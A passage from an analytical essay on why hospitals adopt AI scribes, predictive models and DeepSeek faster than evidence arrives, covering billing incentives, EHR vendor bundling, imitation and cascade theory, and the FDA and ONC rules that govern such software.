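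Other published gains are higher. A KLAS case study of the scribe company Suki found gains of up to $1,000 per provider per month, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, but case studies tend to feature customers who did well. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes high hopes that scribes and billing software would cut administrative costs. Six months later, the institute found that the tools were raising health costs and that one health system had gained $1,004 per provider per month, according to Bruce's *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026). The accounting firm PwC also named AI documentation among the largest drivers of rising medical costs for employers in 2027, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

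Falling Medicare rates make the extra revenue more attractive. Most doctors' rates will drop by 2.31% in January 2027, mainly because a one-year increase expires, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). The conversion factor will be $32.63 (Blake, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, 2026). If the illustrative doctor bills half of the 240 visits at each level and the unit values stay the same, the cut costs about $640 a month. Moving 16 more visits a month to level 4 would make up for it.

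### Which budget pays

Hospitals usually keep two budgets. The capital budget pays for things that last for years, such as buildings and scanners. Departments submit requests months ahead, a committee ranks them, and those ranked too low wait until the next year. The operating budget pays for running costs such as wages, drugs and supplies, and managers can often spend from it, up to some limit, without going to the capital committee.

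Hospitals normally pay for software subscriptions out of the operating budget. An AI scribe at $2,500 a doctor costs $250,000 a year for 100 doctors. A one-time purchase of that size would compete with a new ultrasound machine, but a hospital can start a subscription with 20 doctors for $50,000 a year and add the rest later. The subscription can also replace an existing operating expense, as it did when Vanderbilt cut back on human scribes.

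Pilots are even easier to pay for. Some hospitals have a small innovation fund that can cover them, and vendors often discount or waive their fees during a pilot. By the time the finance department considers the full contract, some doctors already rely on the tool and will complain if it goes away.

Somebody has to defend the cost of a subscription every year, which favors tools whose results show up within a year. Billing codes and visit counts change within a quarter and the finance department already tracks them, but a change in deaths or strokes could take years to detect in a single hospital. Vendors' marketing and pricing reflect this. Abridge's *Ambient AI for Revenue Cycle* promises "audit-ready, billable" documentation, and *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Cleveland Clinic's vendor has started tying its fees to measured clinical,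 operational and financial outcomes. A vendor would be unlikely to take on that risk unless buyers were asking for proof of a return.

A flat price per doctor is easy to budget for, but some AI products don't have one. In Bruce (2026), *‘It could be $10. It could be $10K’*, hospital technology chiefs say Epic's AI bill is hard to forecast because it depends on how much people use the tools, which model handles the work and how many patients write to the chatbot. This could slow the adoption of AI agents, which may take a different number of steps on every task.

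Many proven practices look much worse in the operating budget. Suppose a nurse who phones heart failure patients after they go home costs $120,000 a year in salary and benefits. The same money would buy scribes for 48 doctors at $2,500 each, and if each scribe moves 12 visits a month up a billing level, together they bring in about $279,000 a year. The hospital can't bill for most of the nurse's calls. If the calls work, some patients don't come back, and the hospital loses the payment for their second stay. Avoiding Medicare's penalty for too many readmissions offsets some of that loss, but the scribes are still easier to approve.

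A lack of revenue explains only part of the slow adoption. Doctors can bill for several of the procedures on Balas and Boren's list, including mammograms and diabetic eye exams, but those took many years to reach most patients. A fee gives a clinic a reason to offer an exam, but patients also have to come in for it.

### Eleven months at McLeod Health

*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, by Frost, Collier and colleagues, is the best account of a purchase from the buyer's side. They work for the buyer, McLeod Health, which has seven hospitals and more than 1,200 clinicians in the Carolinas, so they had a stake in showing that McLeod chose well.

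McLeod began looking at scribe vendors in February 2024 and invited four to a live test that spring. Three McLeod doctors saw patients played by staff and hospital leaders, working from 15 scripts with difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. The vendors had to hand over their notes immediately, and 25 people, including billing specialists, ranked them without knowing which vendor had produced which. The criteria included billing quality, accuracy and readability. About 30 doctors then watched the two best vendors demonstrate their software inside Epic's EHR and voted. One vendor won so clearly that McLeod canceled a planned side-by-side trial. It started a 90-day pilot of the winner in October, with no usage fees, and rolled the scribe out across the system in January 2025.

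The purchase took 11 months from the first market scan to the rollout. Veroscribe's *Abridge AI Scribe Review 2026* gives three to six months as the typical time to buy Abridge, but Veroscribe sells a competing scribe and benefits if Abridge seems hard to get. In either case, a hospital would finish buying long before a two-year trial could produce results.

McLeod selected its scribe more carefully than most descriptions of these purchases suggest. It explicitly tested whether the notes would bill well, but not whether patients would be healthier. The pilot's conditions were also favorable, since McLeod picked doctors who were already among the fastest 30% at documentation, and the analysis covered only those who used the scribe in more than 20% of visits. The 28.3% drop in time spent on notes is based on 23 clinicians.

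Frost and colleagues project a revenue gain of $2,629 per provider per month, far above the other estimates. They report that level 4 visits by returning patients rose by 3.8% and that returning patients' visits overall rose by 8.5%. If the 3.8% means percentage points, a rough calculation with 2026 Medicare fees attributes about 85% of the gain to the extra visits. For each visit the doctor was already doing, the higher levels add about $1.50, while the extra visits, at an average fee of about $115, add nearly $10. Doctors saw more patients even though McLeod's leaders had told them to use the time they saved to cut evening work. The study compared doctors before and after the scribe arrived, without a comparison group, so the extra visits may have had another cause, such as the season.

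### Computer-aided mammography

Medicare has already tried paying for AI that reads images alongside a doctor. In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, software that marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, and its use then spread (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026, *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*). By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. If use was near zero in 2001, it grew by about 10 percentage points a year, three times the average pace of Balas and Boren's nine procedures, which included mammography itself.

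The large studies came after most of this growth had begun. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which started using the software during the study. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before the software arrived and 87.2% afterwards. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms.

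Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Their data address most of two possible objections to the earlier study, that the radiologists were new to the software and that it was working from film. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and cleared healthy women at almost the same rate. Neither study randomized anyone, but it's unlikely that a useful tool would show no benefit in both.

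Hospitals kept using the software after the 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues. Medicare paid separately for it until 2017, when new billing codes included it in the fee for the mammogram. Since then a clinic has earned the same with or without it, and billing records no longer show who uses it. Later AI for mammograms got a better test in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the first results, published in 2023, radiologists using AI had 44% less reading work and found no fewer cancers.

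The comparison with AI scribes is imperfect because a clinic earned the mammography fee every time it ran the software, whether or not the marks helped, while insurers need not pay for the use of a scribe. A scribe brings in extra money only if the doctor uses it, signs the note, and either bills at a higher level or sees more patients. But mammography shows that a tool can become standard because of a fee, and that evidence against it may do little to reduce its use while the fee lasts.

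### How payment shapes what hospitals buy

Economists found this pattern in hospitals long before AI. Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, studied a 1983 reform of Medicare, which had previously reimbursed its share of whatever hospitals spent. The reform introduced a fixed price per stay for running costs, which are mostly wages, but Medicare kept reimbursing its share of capital costs for some years. Before the reform, if half of a hospital's patients were on Medicare, a $100,000 machine and $100,000 of nursing each cost it about $50,000 after reimbursement. Afterward, the machine still cost about $50,000, but the nursing cost the full $100,000. As these incentives would predict, hospitals with more Medicare patients moved further from staff toward equipment. They also adopted more new medical technologies.

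Medicare doesn't reimburse scribe licenses that way, but billing for higher visit levels similarly offsets the price of the software. Hospitals have no such offset for a nurse's pay for making follow-up calls.

*Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care* (Chandra and Skinner, 2012) divides treatments into three kinds. The first, such as HIV drugs, help nearly everyone who gets them and are hard to overuse. The second, such as the stents that hold arteries open, help some patients a great deal and others hardly at all. The third, such as extra days in intensive care for chronically ill patients, have unclear value. Health improves most in countries that adopt the first kind, and costs grow fastest in countries that widely adopt the other two. A fee-for-service insurer typically pays the same for a stent whether or not the patient needed it, so the fee encourages overuse as much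 as good use.

Paying hospitals a fixed amount per patient per year would remove the reward for billing a higher visit level. But fixed payments may give hospitals too little reason to adopt AI that does improve patients' health, according to a Peterson institute report covered in Medical Economics' *MEC Practice Academy 11.19*. They also leave some billing motive, because insurers often adjust them for how sick the patient is, using the diagnoses in the record. Abridge advertises that its notes capture the detail behind those adjustments too.

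## The view that vendors and imitation drive purchases

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 48.8% of hospitals using Epic's electronic health record had generative AI in it in 2024, compared with 15.6% of hospitals using Oracle's. If hospitals bought AI only to reduce doctors' paperwork and raise revenue, the two groups would have bought it at about the same pace, because their doctors presumably dislike paperwork equally and Medicare pays both groups by the same rules.

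Some of this gap comes from the kinds of hospital that choose Epic. If we include hospitals that planned to add generative AI within a year, Epic's lead over Oracle was 37.5 percentage points, but it fell to 21.9 points after Everson and colleagues adjusted for size, teaching status, ownership and other characteristics. After similar adjustments, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) put Epic's lead over all other vendors at about 20 points in 2025, in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

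They also found that 77% of all hospitals had generative AI in 2025. The 2024 survey question covered only generative AI integrated with the EHR, and by that measure adoption nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% to 61%. In 2024, 56% of hospitals had said that they had generative AI or would within a year, so at 61%, hospitals as a group slightly exceeded their plans.

### Adding AI to software the hospital already runs

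A hospital that buys AI from a new company has to negotiate a contract, review how the company protects patient data, connect the product to the EHR and persuade clinicians to open another window. An EHR vendor can avoid most of this because it already has a contract and handles the data, and it can put a draft reply in the window where doctors answer patients' messages. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*, Sha Edathumparampil, who runs technology at Baptist Health South Florida, welcomed Epic's new AI tools because clinicians won't have to open several applications. Many hospitals got Epic's sepsis model this way, before outside researchers had tested it.

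The EHR vendor's advantage depends on the task. Among hospitals that use AI to draft messages to patients, 77% rely only on their EHR vendor's tool, according to Richwine and colleagues. For interpreting medical images, 73% rely only on other sources, probably because scans usually sit in a separate system. Hospitals that had any AI from their EHR vendor used AI for about 2.5 more of the survey's 16 tasks than similar hospitals that had none from theirs. Hospitals keen on AI may buy more AI of every kind, so bundling may not explain all of the difference.

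Of the hospitals that have generative AI, 85% use a product from an outside company and 61% use one from their EHR vendor, which doesn't fit a simple version of the bundling argument. The vendor may matter more as the owner of the platform that outside products connect to. Epic runs a marketplace for these products called Showroom. A hospital still has to do its own security review of a product listed there, but it can expect the product to work with Epic and can ask other customers what their reviews found, which should shorten its own review.

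In *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Noori, Boussina and colleagues counted at least 377 American health systems and providers that had tried or adopted generative AI by May 2025, with 70 tools from 49 companies. But a few vendors dominate. More than 80% of Epic hospitals with an ambient scribe use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge or ThinkAndor, according to Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted*. The EHR market is concentrated too. The table's shares of hospitals and beds come from KLAS, as reported in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*, and its last column comes from Everson and colleagues.

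| EHR vendor | Share of hospitals, 2025 | Share of beds, 2024 | Its hospitals with generative AI in the EHR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% | 54.9% | 48.8% |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% | 22.1% | 15.6% |
| Meditech | 14.7% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

Hospitals rarely change their EHR, and the number making an EHR purchase decision fell 40% in 2025. KLAS attributes the fall partly to hospitals preferring AI and other tools with quicker financial returns. An EHR vendor therefore has years to sell AI to the same hospitals, and outside companies risk losing those customers when it does. Hospital technology chiefs have dropped some AI products because Epic made them redundant, according to *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026). Epic is now also adding AI agents, which it describes as "embedded into existing workflows" and able to act across clinical, financial and operational tasks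 (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 things to know about AI at Epic*).

### Success stories and free pilots

Vendors also influence what hospitals hear about a product. Epic tells customers that its AI has helped The Christ Hospital catch lung cancer early, and that almost 70% of the cases treated there are at stage I or II, well above the national share. But a comparison with the national average can't show what the AI contributed. We would need to know what share of cases the hospital caught early before it had the software, and whether it was also screening more people. Epic also reports that nurses at three health systems use more than 90% of the end-of-shift notes its AI drafts. This is better evidence that the product is convenient, though Epic chose which health systems to report.

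David Whitling, the chief medical information officer of Boulder Community Health in Colorado, told Becker's Hospital Review that early marketing had set unrealistic expectations and that the hospital's own data showed only modest time savings. He thought health systems that had bought AI to see more patients were probably disappointed.

Startups can offer hospitals cheap trials because their investors expect them to lose money while they win customers. McLeod Health's free 90-day pilot, for example, covered 49 clinicians. At the $208 a month per clinician that Sacra estimates for Abridge, the pilot would have cost the vendor about $31,000 in revenue. Fees from the 250 clinicians McLeod added afterward would have covered that in less than three weeks. Investors' money probably matters more for expensive help, such as the trainers and round-the-clock chat line that Ambience provided at the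 Cleveland Clinic.

Spending on healthcare AI reached $1.4 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 total, according to Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026). Qventus sells AI to hospitals, so it benefits if they believe other hospitals are buying it.

### Copying respected hospitals

Two well-known theories explain why that belief might be enough to make a hospital buy. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field grow alike. The first is that governments and funders make the same demands of all of them. The second is that their managers train at the same schools, join the same associations and move between employers, taking ideas with them. The third, which best fits hospital AI, is that organizations unsure which methods will achieve their goals tend to copy others that seem successful or respectable.

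Copying other hospitals protects managers. If an AI scribe fails at a hospital that bought what the Cleveland Clinic bought, few people will blame the person who signed the contract. Meanwhile, the board of a hospital without AI may ask why it has fallen behind. A tool can spread this way even among hospitals that doubt it works, because having it makes a hospital look modern.

Qventus' *The AI pilot to payoff gap is widening* offers some support. In its survey of technology leaders at 60 health systems, 94% thought delays in deploying AI would put them at a competitive disadvantage, yet 80% struggled to measure the return on what they had already bought. But fear of falling behind can be sensible when AI saves competitors money, and a vendor ran the survey.

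### When a hospital should ignore its own doubts

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that copying can become the norm even when nobody cares about appearances. Their theory assumes only that organizations can see what others decided but not why.

Suppose five hospitals decide in turn whether to buy a new tool that has an even chance of being worthwhile. Each runs a small pilot that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and sees which earlier hospitals bought the tool but not their pilot results. It buys the tool if it's more likely than not to be worthwhile, and follows its own pilot if the evidence is evenly balanced.

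| Hospital | Its own pilot | What earlier purchases reveal | Chance the tool is worthwhile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Nothing | 70% | Buys |
| B | Good | One good pilot | 84% | Buys |
| C | Bad | Two good pilots | 70% | Buys |
| D | Bad | Two good pilots | 70% | Buys |
| E | Bad | Two good pilots | 70% | Buys |

Hospital C's pilot went badly, but C can work out that A and B must both have had good pilots, or they wouldn't have bought. C's bad pilot cancels one of the good ones, which leaves the chance that the tool is worthwhile at 70%, so C buys. D learns nothing from C's purchase, because C would have bought whatever its pilot showed. D and every later hospital are therefore in the same position as C, and they buy regardless of their own pilots. Yet three of the five pilots went badly, and anyone who saw all five would put the chance at only 30%.

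With these numbers, about 16% of worthless tools would set off a run of purchases like this one. Such a run is also easy to stop. If another hospital published a bad pilot before C decided, that result and C's own bad pilot would cancel the two good ones, and C wouldn't buy. If cascades explain hospitals' AI purchases, a well-run trial with disappointing results should slow them quickly. A hospital that is protecting its reputation, or that got the tool with its EHR, has less reason to react to the trial.

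Hospitals do talk to each other, so they see more than the theory assumes. But much of what they see is success stories, and even several of those are weak evidence when nobody publishes the failures. The theory also assumes that the first buyers are at least as careful as the rest, which the data on generative AI only partly support. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals with predictive AI whether they routinely checked it for accuracy, checked it for bias and monitored it after launch. In 2024, 61% of the hospitals that did one of the three already had generative AI, as did 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none.

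Some hospitals newly counted as adopters did not make the decision themselves. About seven in ten American hospitals belong to a multi-hospital system, which often buys software for all its hospitals. In 2024, for example, ten health systems chose Epic for 108 hospitals, and two of those systems accounted for 67. A rise in adoption that looks like dozens of hospitals copying each other may therefore be the result of decisions by a few systems.

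### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable language model that anyone could download and use commercially for free. Hospitals could use it without waiting for their electronic health record vendor to offer it or paying a subscription for each doctor, although some companies sold machines with it already installed. By early March, at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and decision support, according to Shen's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*.

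Shen reports on a *JAMA* commentary in which Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine in Beijing, and other researchers asked whether hospitals were moving too quickly. They warned that DeepSeek can produce convincing errors, and that doctors might trust it too much or lose time checking it when a patient needs a quick decision. Many hospitals ran the model on their own computers to protect patients' privacy, but the researchers pointed out that this makes hospitals responsible for security, which they often aren't equipped to handle. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a more enthusiastic commentary, credited the systems with making patient follow-up 40 times more efficient.

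Later evidence favors the cautious side. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals for DeepSeek announcements up to June 2025. Within a month of the first announcement on February 10, 33 hospitals had announced 37 models, and by June, 48 had announced 58. Of the 58, 60% were meant to help with diagnosis and 40% with recommending treatment. Hospitals reported testing 21 before launch and gave results for 13, but never explained how they ran the tests.

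Independent research came too late to guide the first buyers. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek's medical performance. Only two were published before April, and none of the 27 tested a model that one of these hospitals had installed. The hospitals claimed 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while studies that compared DeepSeek's answers with known diagnoses found 62% to 89%. The hospitals may have tested easier cases or adapted the model to their own work, and some may have done careful tests without publishing them.

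Jiang and colleagues suggest that social media added to the pressure because hospitals didn't want to look technologically backward, which is close to DiMaggio and Powell's account. A cascade seems less likely, because few of the early hospitals reported pilots that others could have learned from. But DeepSeek became available to every hospital on the same day, so many could have adopted it within weeks without watching each other. Government pressure is another possibility. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes national plans from March 2025 that call for extensive use of large AI models, and public hospitals would have reason to follow them.

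China's experience shows that hospitals can adopt AI before the evidence is in, even without an EHR vendor to bundle it. It is less clear whether they went on to use it much, and ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* gives a skeptical account.

### How McLeod Health tried to avoid imitation

McLeod set up its scribe evaluation partly to avoid being swayed by famous vendors. Its leaders had assumed that a well-established company would suit them best, but a lesser-known one beat a prominent competitor. Frost and colleagues don't name the winner, though they thank staff at the scribe company Suki for data.

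McLeod bought the product that came second in the blind ranking of notes from the simulated visits, with 44 points to the winner's 57. When both companies demonstrated their software inside Epic, about 90% of the doctors watching preferred the runner-up, and the technical reviewers liked features that went beyond notes, including chart summaries, voice commands and help with billing codes. Those features are reasonable things to want, but the vendors ran the demonstrations themselves, and everyone knew whose product was whose.

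Frost and colleagues didn't check the winner's marketing claims one by one. In the pilot, the median time spent on notes fell by 48 seconds per appointment, from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes. Evening work fell from 5.6 to 3.6 hours over four weeks, though this could be due to chance, and doctors finished hardly any more notes on the same day. Patients' ratings of how well their doctor listened rose by 8.4 points, but there was no comparison group. McLeod's own revenue projection was more than double the top figure in KLAS's case study of Suki, so in this case the buyer was more optimistic than the published success story.

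McLeod's case shows that a hospital of ordinary means can choose between vendors without simply buying the best-known name, but not that it escaped imitation altogether. McLeod drew its shortlist partly from KLAS listings, and it compared vendors after deciding that it wanted a scribe. It then relied on imitation to get doctors to use the product. Colleagues' example worked better than formal training, and McLeod made 12 testimonial videos to spread it. After Frost and colleagues submitted their paper, the vendor invited Frost to join its advisory board.

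### Complaints from clinical leaders

In September 2026, chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major health systems complained that AI investment was outrunning strategic planning and that the gap was growing (Dyrda, 2026, *Health systems invest billions in AI*). Two days later, *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make* (Dyrda, 2026) reported five recurring failures of strategy that clinical leaders thought were putting patient safety and financial returns at risk.

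These officers often compete with finance and technology departments for budget control, so they have an interest in calling other people's purchases undisciplined. But surveys of buyers also suggest a lack of discipline. Half of healthcare leaders in a late-2025 survey said their organizations had generative AI, and only 45% of those had measured the financial return, according to McKinsey's *The health system CEO imperative*. In Qventus's survey, 39% of technology leaders had no process for benchmarking their AI.

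Poor measurement is consistent with both imitation and vendor persuasion, since a hospital that buys a tool to keep up with others, or because its EHR vendor offers it, can do so without setting a target for the tool to meet. But even a hospital that wants to check a purchase may lack the data because, as Noori and colleagues point out, medicine has no standard way to record when a clinician used an AI tool, for which patient and with what result.

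## The view that nobody requires evidence

Hospitals could take AI from their record vendor, or copy the Cleveland Clinic, without seeing a trial because American law seldom requires one for this kind of software. If this explains why they adopted AI so quickly, they are as cautious as they were before. They have evidence for new drugs because a regulator requires drug companies to produce it, but nobody requires it from the companies that sell AI scribes and risk scores.

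### What four products have to show

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the FDA that the drug is safe and works for a stated use, normally with at least one large controlled trial. Unless a new device is high-risk, like an artificial heart valve, its maker usually has to show only that it is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, and can often do so without a trial on patients. Most AI programs that read scans reached the market that way, which helps explain why Lunde found so few outcome studies of AI devices.

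| Product | What the maker must show before a hospital may use it | Who checks | Must patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | It is safe and works for a stated use | FDA | Yes, though a lab result can sometimes stand in for health |
| New moderate-risk device | It is about as safe and effective as a similar device | FDA | Rarely |
| Predictive model in the EHR | Nothing to the FDA if the model is exempt, but the vendor must disclose facts about it until December 28, 2026 | The hospital, if it chooses | No |
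| Ambient AI scribe | Nothing about accuracy or health, though privacy and recording laws apply | The hospital, if it chooses | No |

Other parts of medicine don't require evidence either. No federal agency approves a new operation or a new way of staffing a ward, and doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition that no trial has covered. Regulation also can't explain why proven care spreads slowly, since most of the delay Balas and Boren measured came after the landmark trials. Hospitals were as free to install vaccination reminders, which had good evidence, as they later were to install AI scribes. So the lack of a requirement explains how hospitals could buy AI before the trials, but something else, such as pressure from tired doctors or the billing office, must explain why they wanted to.

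### When software counts as a medical device

In December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from FDA oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded it from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the four conditions that software must meet to qualify for the exclusion. The software must not analyze an image or a signal from a lab test or monitor. It must work with medical information, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must also be able to check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

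Suppose a program reads a patient's chart and suggests a blood thinner, citing the guideline and the heart rhythm diagnosis behind the suggestion. The doctor can check both in a minute, so the program doesn't count as a medical device. A version that reads the heart tracing itself doesn't qualify for this exclusion because it analyzes a signal. A version that gives only a score computed from 200 variables probably doesn't qualify either, because the doctor can't follow the reasoning. The exclusion therefore suits old-fashioned reminders better than machine learning.

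In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the law strictly and counted software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or offered one recommendation instead of a list. The agency replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. It still considers such software a device, but it now chooses not to enforce the rules against some of it. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) gives the agency's example of a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. A company can sell that program without review, but the program would need review if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The FDA hasn't said how short the time frame must be before review is required.

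Lawyers who advise device companies disagree about how much this changed. Covington doesn't see a fundamental shift, since the FDA kept most of its policies and still regulates software for time-critical decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push toward deregulation that the agency made without asking for public comment, and they wonder whether it put innovation ahead of safety. They point out that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA's interpretation of the law barely changed, but a company with a long-term heart risk score can now skip a review that it needed in 2025, and the FDA could reverse that without going to Congress.

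The models most likely to affect a patient on a ward seem to be subject to FDA regulation. A score that warns of sepsis within hours is more like the 24-hour prediction than the long-term one. Yet Epic's sepsis model spread through hospitals without FDA clearance, so part of the gap comes from what the agency enforces rather than what Congress exempted.

Scribes have an easier route because the FDA has signaled that clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four conditions. The new guidance also lets a program turn a radiologist's written findings into a report summary with a suggested diagnosis, as long as a clinician reviews the summary and the program doesn't read the image. Covington notes that the guidance never mentions AI, although the FDA announced it as an AI measure. A scribe that starts suggesting diagnoses or treatments gets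 closer to being a device, but nobody outside the agency can say exactly when it becomes one.

Companies' choices about what to sell are the best evidence that these lines matter. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them and none that use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the outlet that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to things like administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Hospitals may have ended up with so much AI for notes and billing partly because vendors could sell it without FDA authorization. But review doesn't keep AI off the market when the technology is older and the FDA knows how to test it, as the 1,500 authorized devices show.

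### The disclosure rule and its repeal

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's record-sharing programs. More than 96% of hospitals use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC could therefore reach nearly every U.S. hospital by regulating the vendors.

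ONC used this power for AI in a 2024 rule, HTI-1. From January 2025, a vendor whose certified software included a predictive model had to give users 31 facts about it, including who built and paid for the model, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the vendor would monitor it. People in the field called this a model card or compared it to a nutrition label. The vendor also had to manage the model's risks. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could have stayed certified after disclosing that its sepsis score missed half of all cases. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule applied only to models that came as part of certified software, so it did not cover an AI scribe that a hospital bought separately.

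ONC has now repealed the requirement. It proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have abolished 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on AI. In the final rule of October 26, 2026, it abolished only 14 and kept 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC thus spared 20 criteria that it had planned to remove, but it went ahead with dropping the model cards and the risk management duties. The repeal takes effect on December 28, 2026, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

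According to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency justified the repeal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. When it proposed the repeal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, though no rule requires the models themselves to show clinical utility.

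The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings is the present value of about $108 million a year forever. It covers all of HTI-5, so the model cards account for only some of it.

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed dropping the label. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not doctors on a night shift. Those teams could use it to question a vendor before buying and later to compare the vendor's promises with the results. That seems right, and it weakens ONC's argument about clinicians. Few patients read a drug's trial reports, but they benefit because other people read them.

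The repeal comes too late to explain why hospitals adopted AI so fast, though. The share of hospitals with generative AI in the EHR nearly doubled in 2025, the first year of the disclosure rule. Much generative AI may have fallen outside the rule, and disclosure may not deter buyers.

Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the approval rate to 84%, overturning about 58% of the software's non-approvals. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the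 records. Hospitals that buy a predictive model rarely have comparable figures.

### What hospitals check for themselves

With the federal requirements mostly gone, checking AI falls to hospitals. Many now have an AI committee, usually with doctors, technology staff, lawyers and privacy officers, that reviews a tool before it goes live and can reject it. The committee's review depends on what the vendor will share. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and request them again with every model update. A system with 20 hospitals can probably insist on this, but a single rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

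A survey from August 2026 suggests that health systems check AI tools unevenly. KLAS and the Center for Connected Medicine, part of the Pittsburgh health system UPMC, questioned just over two dozen health system leaders. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026), 92% said their organizations evaluate outside AI tools before deploying them, through methods ranging from formal testing protocols to small pilots and informal checks. Only 44% had a dedicated place to test the tools, and 63% called their AI strategy developing or ad hoc. With so few respondents, one different answer would move each figure by about 4 points, so the 92% only roughly matches the federal survey in which most hospitals reported testing their models. But the gap between 92% and 44% is large enough to take seriously, and about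 half of the organizations that evaluate AI seem to have no dedicated place to test it.

Private bodies have started to oversee how hospitals use AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is not binding. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, and in August the New Jersey system Hackensack Meridian Health became the first to earn it. Inspectors look at a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, staff training and efforts to reduce bias. They don't evaluate individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A hospital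 could therefore be certified while using a sepsis score that doesn't help patients, as long as it has a sound process for overseeing the score.

The American College of Radiology plans something similar for radiology departments, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, began accepting reports of AI errors from hospitals and clinics in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports could eventually show which products make errors, but only when somebody notices the error and connects it with the software.

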